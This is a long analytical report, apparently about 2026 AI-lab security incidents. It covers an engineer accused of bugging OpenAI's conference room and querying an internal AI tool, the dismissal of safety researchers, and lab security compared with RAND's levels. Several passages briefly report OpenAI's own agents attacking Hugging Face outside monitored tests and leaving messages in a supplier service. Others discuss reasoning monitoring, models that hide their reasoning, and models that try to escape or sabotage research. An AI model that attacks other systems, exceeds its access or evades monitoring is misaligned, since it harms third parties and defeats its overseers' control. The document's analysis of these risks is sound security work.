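The conference room had no camera in late September, so there is no footage of anyone installing the device. OpenAI then put in a camera, which on 5 October recorded Alfozan apparently looking behind the television. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes this as footage of him planting the device, but OpenAI had found the device five days earlier. At about the same time, staff opened a bag that Alfozan had left in another room. According to OpenAI, the bag held his wallet, his identification and a second, similar device.

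Watching the room was a good decision because it gave OpenAI evidence it would not have had if it had confronted Alfozan at once. But it also kept someone under suspicion on staff for several more days. OpenAI fired him on the day of his arrest and has not said whether it had limited his access to its systems before then.

### What he allegedly asked an internal AI tool

Prosecutors allege that before 28 September Alfozan asked an internal productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting room capacity, calendars, senior leaders' whereabouts and meetings with outside partners. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, identified a tool he used as OpenAI's Codex.

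He also allegedly asked Codex repeatedly about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. Prosecutors say he looked for information about ministry officials' 9 September visit to OpenAI and later asked for any internal context, such as Slack messages. Investigators also reported that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relayed a Fortune report.

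The published accounts describe Alfozan's questions in more detail than the answers he received. If the folder belonged to OpenAI, he could read at least some material about the company's dealings with a government, and an engineer would rarely need such material. The alleged bugging suggests that he could not learn everything he wanted by asking.

OpenAI's "information tenting" covers research projects, but calendars and visitor arrangements are harder to restrict because people need them to organise their work. An AI assistant makes this openness riskier, even if it only shows employees what they already have permission to see. A curious employee no longer has to know which folder, calendar or Slack channel to look in, because he can ask the assistant to search all of them.

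The assistant also kept a record of his questions, which presumably helped investigators, though such a record is most useful if someone reads it in time. An engineer who repeatedly asks where executives meet might have a good reason, such as arranging a demonstration, but a manager could check in a minute. No report suggests that OpenAI noticed the questions before it found the device.

### The recordings

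On 23 November, prosecutors said in a filing that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many involved discussions of "what may be trade secrets". The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's report on the filing under the title *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*.

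Alfozan had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them according to their content and used AI to transcribe some of them. He also appeared to have uploaded at least some to Dropbox. Investigators found a photograph on his phone of a confidential document that seemed to set out terms for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

Antena 3 reported that the recordings ran to more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. It also reported that Alfozan made them with the device behind the television. That cannot be right if the other dates are correct, because the device was in place for about two days and could have recorded at most 48 hours of audio. OpenAI also recovered no files from its memory card. If the filing is accurate, someone must have recorded most of the meetings with another device or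 a phone, or with the same device planted earlier.

How long the device had been recording affects how well OpenAI's security staff seem to have done. Antena 3 reported that they found it during a routine check. Finding it within two days would be impressive, but if it had been recording for most of September, they found it only after dozens of meetings.

The 160 hours may also include a lot of material unrelated to OpenAI. At a hearing on 24 November, prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices and that dozens of them captured meetings at OpenAI.

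### The defence and the evidence of foreign direction

Alfozan's lawyers have described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3. That could explain a $24 circuit board and questions about how to program it. It is much harder to reconcile with transcripts and carefully labelled recordings of other people's meetings, if prosecutors have described those correctly.

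William Pernik, who represented Alfozan in October, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked people not to make assumptions based on his client being Saudi. In a later filing, the defence argued that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had been open with investigators, giving them access to his phone.

Prosecutors have not settled on a motive. In an 18 October filing, they wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The business motive is at least plausible. The Los Angeles Times reported that Alfozan was listed as a partner at a Riyadh venture capital firm and had spoken on a podcast about forming a group of Saudi professionals to advise companies at home. Someone in that position could profit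 from knowing OpenAI's plans, even if no government had asked for them.

The alleged evidence of a Saudi government role consists mostly of Alfozan's contacts with prominent Saudis. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative and told him on WhatsApp that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", a common way of agreeing. He was also in touch with the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, who attended a round table Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September. Antena 3 described Alfozan as OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a regular in circles connecting Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia, so officials had obvious reasons to court him openly.

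The family's travel plans look worse for him. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby left the United States the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. Pernik said the trip was booked in advance and that Alfozan had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. The payment suggests someone in the Saudi armed forces wanted to help the family, but it does not establish why. None of the reported messages includes a request for recordings, and the reported filings do not identify anyone who received a recording.

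The same federal prosecutors' office previously charged two former Twitter employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. In *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, the office alleged that they had passed information about Twitter users to Saudi officials. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors have described his contact with officials but have not described him passing information to them.

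### The case in court

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October because he might flee to a country without an extradition treaty with the United States. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bail the court set and to refuse him travel documents, but Tse said, according to UA.News, that a $1 million guarantee had to be weighed against Alfozan's possible access to much larger sums.

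The indictment followed on 27 October. It charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. The headline states as fact that he bugged the office, which is for the trial to decide.

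Judge Vince Chhabria, who had thrown out Ding's espionage convictions in August, questioned at a November hearing whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. Prosecutors then said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His lawyer, David Rizk, cited this in a motion for his release. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed "that the government's investigation is complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a blog post based on CNBC's reporting.

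Tse granted the motion on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. At the same hearing, Parker told him that investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The two statements can both be true because possession alone does not prove theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner.

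Alfozan had to put up $500,000, with three friends guaranteeing the rest of the $1 million bond. He also had to wear an ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. The next day, prosecutors asked for a judge to revoke his release, and KQED reported that they would argue the request in court on 3 December. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

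### What OpenAI and the government told the public

OpenAI published its account on X in the week of 13 October, when the court unsealed the complaint. It said it had found the device, identified an employee, fired him and referred the matter to the FBI, but did not name him. No separate message to staff has become public. Keeping quiet before the arrest made sense, since an announcement would have warned the suspect. After the arrest, everyone who had spoken in the room, including visitors from governments and partner companies, had reason to want more information, but it isn't known what OpenAI told them.

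The company also said it had no indication that the employee had been "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors' later claims do not contradict this, but the company's assurance did not cover recorded conversations. According to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments. A recording of such a meeting could expose algorithmic secrets even if no one accessed the code.

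Federal officials presented the case as a national security matter from the first day. FBI director Kash Patel said Alfozan had allegedly tried to record discussions of OpenAI's "super intelligence technology". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why President Trump's creation of a "Super Intelligence Force" was so important. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, spoke about the threat of AI technology theft.

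These statements went well beyond the charge. About five weeks later, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage. The investigation may still find some, but readers of the October announcements could reasonably have thought the government already had such evidence. The officials also had a policy to promote, and OpenAI used its post to advertise what its models could do for security.

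### The comparison with 2023

OpenAI found the device on 30 September and agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, so the company took at most nine days to bring in the FBI. The exact date of the referral is not public. OpenAI never called the FBI after the 2023 forum breach. In both cases, the information at risk was what employees told one another about their work, and no customer data was known to be involved.

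The decision whether to call the FBI was easier in 2026 because OpenAI had a physical device, a suspect in its own offices and possible evidence of a crime in progress. In 2023, executives were dealing with an outsider who had already taken what he wanted and who they believed had no ties to a foreign government. The 2026 suspect was a foreign citizen who had allegedly been searching for his own government's meetings with the company. The same reasoning might well have led the same executives to keep quiet in 2023 and call the FBI in 2026.

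By October 2026, several states were investigating OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack, so concealing another serious incident would have been far riskier than in 2023. The arrest also made the company look vigilant, whereas reporting the forum breach would mainly have drawn attention to a failure.

OpenAI's own inquiry identified a suspect and turned up a memory card, but recovered nothing from the card. After the referral, federal investigators searched Alfozan's home and devices, which OpenAI had no power to do itself. By their account, they found the recordings, the transcripts, the uploads to Dropbox and the photographed document.

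## Employees' warnings about security and how the labs answered them

Some OpenAI employees were complaining about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Reuters investigation from November 2026. Employees took their concerns to top executives and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, according to NDTV's version of the report. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo may therefore not have been the directors' first warning.

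These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. OpenAI responded to each of their main complaints.

| Complaint | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Staff could read code for sensitive projects unrelated to their work | Much of the most sensitive work sits elsewhere, and the monorepo does not contain the critical details of the models |
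| Research documentation sat on GitHub and Slack, where a determined intruder could find it | The company has restricted access to sensitive work |
| Staff often modified internal testing tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems | The company now reviews its internal tools regularly |
| Management did not act on the warnings | OpenAI invests heavily in security, and its recent actions show the programme "doing its job" |

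OpenAI conceded a good deal in its replies about documentation and testing tools, because it described what it does now and did not deny what it did before. The complaint about tools also looks well founded after the events of July 2026, since a review of the test environment might have found that agents could leave messages in the service that supplied their software.

The reply about the monorepo is harder to assess, because the repository reportedly holds many algorithmic secrets and OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a critical detail.

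Reuters' sources spoke after a summer of incidents that made the early warnings look wise. People tend to remember the warnings that came true, and nobody has published the earliest complaints, so it is hard to know how specific they were.

### The emails about monitoring tests

The evidence is better for a warning that came months before the attack on Hugging Face. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, described messages that The New York Times had seen. Two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

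The two employees had identified a real weakness, since OpenAI's automatic monitors did not cover the tests that led to the attack. It isn't known whether their emails mentioned these tests. If they did, the release schedule was a poor reason not to monitor them, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage.

Employees also asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They told the Times that the company dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". His quoted comments did not address the emails.

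The employees said that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security and that Altman was not closely involved. Stuckey at first responded defensively to Hacktron, the security firm that reached the monorepo in July, writing in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the problem. He later apologised.

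In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, had trouble getting OpenAI to act on a flaw his team had found. The flaw would let an intruder on an already compromised device read a ChatGPT user's entire chat history and use their browser sessions unseen. The report sat in OpenAI's bug bounty programme until Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all responded. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500. The payment may have been small partly because an attacker needed to control the device first. The delay is more worrying, because most researchers don't have friends at OpenAI they can contact.

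### The reorganisation of 2026

OpenAI put Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, in charge of securing its internal systems. In August he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. Brockman also described putting a quarter of production engineers' projects on hold, which makes the figure fairly reliable, but neither account gives the number of engineers or how long they worked on security.

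An advantage of Sottiaux's appointment is that he has the authority to give engineers time for security work. But as head of product, he will sometimes have to choose between fixing a weakness and launching something, which is the choice that originally worried employees.

OpenAI has also introduced a monitoring system to catch misbehaving agents faster and required engineers to use stronger safeguards in tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. These measures are close to what the two employees had wanted months earlier.

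After Reuters asked for comment on its investigation, OpenAI announced its next security sprint in a post. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduced the post, in which OpenAI argued that defenders must use AI to find flaws "before attackers do". Sprints help clear a backlog, but permissions and forgotten keys build up again unless someone has the permanent job of removing them.

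The claim that recent events showed the security programme working fits the discovery of the recording device reasonably well, but not the Hacktron intrusion, which OpenAI learned about from the people who carried it out.

### Open research and compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation would address much of what the employees complained about. Suppose a lab has 40 research projects and each researcher works on three. One stolen password would expose all 40 projects if everyone can read everything, but only three if researchers can read only their own. Compartments would also limit what could be exposed by an employee who takes a bribe, or by an AI assistant working with an employee's permissions. After a leak, investigators would have far fewer people to question.

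Compartmentalisation makes it harder for staff to get help when something goes wrong. Suppose that Dana, the invented engineer, has a training run that keeps failing. In an open lab, she posts a graph in a shared channel, and someone from another team recognises the problem within the hour. In a compartmentalised lab, that person can't see the graph, and Dana doesn't know whom to ask. A claimed breakthrough also gets less scrutiny when only its own team can examine it than when several hundred competitive colleagues can.

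OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve a fairly open research culture, Reuters reported, partly to attract staff and partly because they think it leads to breakthroughs. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work freely, and a researcher who dislikes working under tight security can usually find another job. But some OpenAI employees have grown more worried about this openness as the models have become more capable.

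Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. His argument makes sense even if the leaders take Chinese espionage seriously. At the 10 per cent slowdown Aschenbrenner assumed, a lab that tightened security would lose about five weeks of progress a year relative to American rivals that did not, while a Chinese lab's theft of its methods would not help those rivals.

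Both OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters noted that extra layers of security could complicate those plans by delaying research. A serious theft just before a sale could do more damage, but unlike the delay, it might never happen.

OpenAI paused training after the July incidents and in September shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, over security concerns, so DePue's claim that it can't give up speed is too strong. However, OpenAI made its largest sacrifices after its agents had attacked another company.

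A lab could let all staff debate whether to build a new kind of model while sharing the exact training recipe only with the people who need it. Some secrets would still come up in these debates, but an intruder who stole one account would no longer get everything.

### What Jacob Coxon said about Slack

Anthropic has faced a similar complaint, supposedly from one of its own researchers. RBC-Ukraine, relaying The Washington Post's report on the Cathedral break-in, wrote that an employee had quit in September because of the risk of discussing critical work on ordinary office chat tools such as Slack. The description matches Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

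Coxon called the race to build superintelligence "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", according to The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He seems to have been objecting to a private company making this decision alone, not to the security of Anthropic's Slack. The surrounding posts are about whether companies can control such systems and whether they should agree to slow down.

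Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron made the complaint about Slack that others attributed to Coxon, but he was criticizing OpenAI. "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" he said to the Times. Cathedral's access to Anthropic's Slack messages suggests that the complaint applies to Anthropic too.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling its secrets. Unlike employees who warned about weak passwords or open repositories, the three had been arguing about how to keep AI systems under control.

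Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. METR's investigators read such reasoning to find out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. During the summer of 2026, researchers at several companies discussed new designs for models that would write out less of their reasoning. Balesni helped write a proposal for labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. He says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

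On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique of this kind. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

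Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. He had helped METR analyse the agents' logs from the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that inquiry. Korbak had raised concerns within OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

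The three researchers gave different accounts of what the company told them:

- Korbak said the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, although, as he put it, "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. By his account, OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets before sharing it.
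- Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, she said, and had reported it at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

If Wang is right, OpenAI left her with access to an executive's mailbox for months after she asked the company to remove it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

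On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers keep talking openly with others in the field. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

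OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In a statement published in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns". It agreed that the industry must preserve monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", without describing one.

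OpenAI's side has some merit. Employees had accused the company of poorly guarding secrets such as a model's design, so it had to investigate a leak. It had not approved Signal for work, and disappearing messages remove evidence that could clear or incriminate the people using them. OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of public criticism. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quoted Korbak's post of 11 September, in which he said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

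OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three researchers leaked anything, and all three deny it. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI did tell him which line of his document was confidential. Privacy and employment law may limit what a company can say publicly about former staff, but they do not prevent it from giving them a written explanation. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether the researchers' advocacy contributed to their dismissal.

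The effect on other staff doesn't depend on the motive. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Their fear could weaken future investigations like METR's, which relied partly on interviews with OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, but as thezvi pointed out, it would have said much the same whether or not it meant it. Its actions since then offer some reassurance. It later said it had run a pilot that embedded METR and Redwood researchers, so it had not cut off outside reviewers as Korbak feared, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. The letter requested this sort of rule, and OpenAI could adopt it without giving up any secrets.

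### Taking a warning outside the company

An employee who wants to warn outsiders about a lab's security has patchy legal protection. Most American employers can fire staff for any reason the law does not forbid. California forbids retaliation against employees who tell the government or their managers about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Its frontier AI law adds protection for certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Federal trade-secret law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

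Poor security is often legal. A lab can keep its research notes on Slack and give every engineer access to its main repository without breaking any obvious rule. An employee who reports this to the FBI may therefore have little protection, and one who tells a journalist or an outside researcher usually has less.

A bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability", including a lapse that could let hackers or foreign entities acquire a company's technology. They would need only a reasonable belief that the vulnerability existed. The bill could help an employee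 with a warning like Aschenbrenner's but would be less useful in a dispute like Korbak's, because METR is a private organisation, not a government agency.

Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session in January. A House discussion draft from June also included whistleblower protections, along with a three-year block on state rules for AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected bipartisan support for some AI laws but considered their timing uncertain under a divided government.

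Employees who raise concerns depend heavily on company policy for protection. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter calling for stronger whistleblower protection. Several current employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy that October, after a public row over its non-disclosure agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy offered few specific guarantees and criticised it for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Employees who lose their jobs may lose valuable future payouts.

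Some people avoid being fired by resigning first. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and David Robinson, a leading member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned and then criticised the company in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Once they leave, however, they can no longer check whether the company has fixed what concerned them.

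## How the labs' defences compare with published security standards

OpenAI's employees complained that its security was weak, and the company replied that it invested heavily in security. Both can be true, because a lab's spending doesn't show which attackers it could stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a scale for describing which attackers a lab could stop, and much of the later work on lab security uses it.

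### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
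|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor sign-in; only the permissions each person or program needs |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers; reviews of suppliers' security; a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | An insider-threat programme; constant testing by hired attackers; two independent layers of defence |
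| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

Each of RAND's security levels (SLs) includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

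SL4's hardware limit on how fast data can leave storage works because weights are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the only connection out of their storage carries one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them, and somebody may notice in that time. The limit would not slow down the theft of a training method that fits in a short message.

RAND did not grade any lab by name in 2024. Many of its experts thought organisations of all kinds had already adopted many of the measures, mostly those at the lower levels. RAND judged that SL5 was impossible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. In the same year, Google DeepMind's first safety framework described the company's baseline as ordinary industry controls and the next step up as roughly SL3, which implied that the baseline was below that level.

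The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top two levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore more reliable for judging defences against criminals than against spies.

### Standards published since 2024

RAND's first report covered only the theft of model weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five matching security levels for algorithmic secrets. The first two mostly require ordinary good practice, which most frontier labs "might already be implementing". The third adds formal labels for sensitive information, an insider-threat programme and barriers between parts of the network. The fourth and fifth could require isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel. From the second level up, each level requires stricter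 compartmentalisation, which some researchers resist.

According to the study, a lab may reasonably choose different levels for different assets. For example, it could protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is drafting a standard for the highest security level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029 and to let a lab reach it within six months of deciding to. The lab would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Nobody could enter the protected areas alone.

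The draft lists some large unsolved problems. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state. Current AI chips also lack some of the protections that Thiergart and colleagues want. The draft counts models that try to escape or sabotage research as a kind of insider, but it does not yet include specific measures against them. The attack on Hugging Face four months later made that omission more serious.

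The draft's acknowledgements list Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, among the contributors. Their involvement does not commit either company to adopting the draft. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI will help attackers who have fewer resources than states.

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on standards. It took public comments until 25 September on a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft follows from the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres and offers basic recommendations. A NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. These efforts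 could do a lot to protect data centres, but the intruders in the known cases mostly got into chat, code and office software.

### What the labs promise and who checks

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, promised that once its models became dangerous enough, it would harden its security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. Google DeepMind tied its first safety framework to RAND's scale of security levels. A lab that aims for SL3 on that scale is not promising to stop a determined state, because that level does not require it.

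OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its rules on what a model can do. Models at or approaching "Critical", the highest danger level, need extra security during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on lab security, quotes and praises this rule but finds few details about the extra security. It also warns that labs may never evaluate some internal models and so would not know that the rule applied to them. The commentary does not mention the July attack, but its concern about internal models fits that case well.

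Anthropic has published more about its security measures. According to the commentary, the company's February 2026 risk report describes limits on outgoing data and a system that lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic enforces the data limits through its network, while SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware. Its published roadmap shows a clear gap between its current security and the security it wants within about a year. Disclosing this gap makes Anthropic look less secure than a company that publishes no targets, but it also gives outsiders targets to hold Anthropic to.

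Outsiders have mostly checked the labs' written commitments rather than their actual defences. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague to check whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent. A lab with a vague framework may still have good security, but outsiders have no way to know.

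METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* noted that labs intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. METR's inquiry at OpenAI in August 2026 did not cover the strength of the company's safeguards. No independent audit of any lab against RAND's security levels appears to be public.

The methods for such an audit are not ready either. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what the field needed most. Protocols for auditing AI companies' security came seventh in importance, and better sharing of information about incidents came second. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to labs, and they disclosed that their employer could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. In any case, the need for audits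 is fairly obvious because outsiders can verify so little.

A separate RAND study of industries such as nuclear power and chemicals found that security rules need someone to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. The labs' voluntary commitments mostly lack both.

### Conflicting estimates of where the labs stand

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written the following year, put the labs at roughly SL3. Neither gave evidence for its rating. The labs may have improved in between. OpenAI, for example, tightened its security considerably in 2025. But the two ratings may also just be different guesses.

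*Security*, a May 2025 talk by a leader of the SL5 Task Force, is more useful because it includes a detail that can be compared with RAND's list. The speaker said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so any lab where this happened fell short of SL2 on that point. She expected the practice to become less common. She also said that labs' actual security levels were not public.

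The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the leading labs have a mix of measures from several security levels. A single grade would hide this mix, which matters because an intruder needs only one weak point. RAND warned that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for a gap in the defences against another.

### The attackers in the known cases

RAND classifies operations by the resources behind them, not by the importance of the people who ordered them. The placements below are rough because the public often knows little about how much time and money an intruder had.

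| Case | Attackers | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's employee forum, 2023 | A private individual, as OpenAI believed | Amateur or professional opportunist |
| Google's AI documents, 2022–23 | An engineer with permission to read them | Insider |
| TanStack attack on OpenAI, 2026 | A suspected criminal group, whose worm attacked anyone it could reach | Professional opportunist |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor and members of an online forum | Insider, with an amateur's methods |
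| OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, 2026 | Hundreds of OpenAI's own agents | No good match |
| OpenAI's monorepo, 2026 | Three experts using commercial AI services | Professional opportunist |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | A well-funded start-up, in about a week | Between opportunist and crime syndicate |
| OpenAI's conference room, 2026 | An engineer, according to prosecutors | Insider |

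State-linked groups were also behind SweetSpecter's failed phishing emails and, according to Google, the Axios attack. RAND would probably count the Axios attack in the second class, even with a state behind it, because it was untargeted and spread malware to anyone who used a popular package.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are hard to match to one of RAND's types of attacker because they started inside OpenAI, as an insider would, but worked in greater numbers than a crime syndicate. OpenAI said the agents had used previously unknown software flaws. RAND's SL3 measures are designed for attackers who may have either inside access or unknown flaws to exploit, so they would have been a reasonable minimum for the test environment.

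### Weak defences or stronger attackers

The Hacktron researchers, who reached OpenAI's monorepo through its help forum, spent far less on AI services than the budget RAND assigns to its second class of attacker. If RAND's scale still holds, SL2 measures should have had a good chance of stopping them.

AI greatly reduced the work the attack required. Mohan Pedhapati estimated that it would have taken two to three months without AI, which would put the operation somewhere between the second and third classes. RAND made its estimates in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially.

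But the forum's tokens had far more permission than they needed, and RAND lists restricting permissions at SL1. If the tokens had been restricted, the researchers would have got no further than the forum, even with the same AI. Without the AI, they might still have used the existing tokens to reach the monorepo a couple of months later.

The case is therefore mainly evidence that a very basic defence was weak. AI reduced the time OpenAI had to discover the problem before somebody exploited it. That matters for every lab, because all large companies have permissions of this kind that they have forgotten about, and they have often relied on attackers not having the time to look for them.

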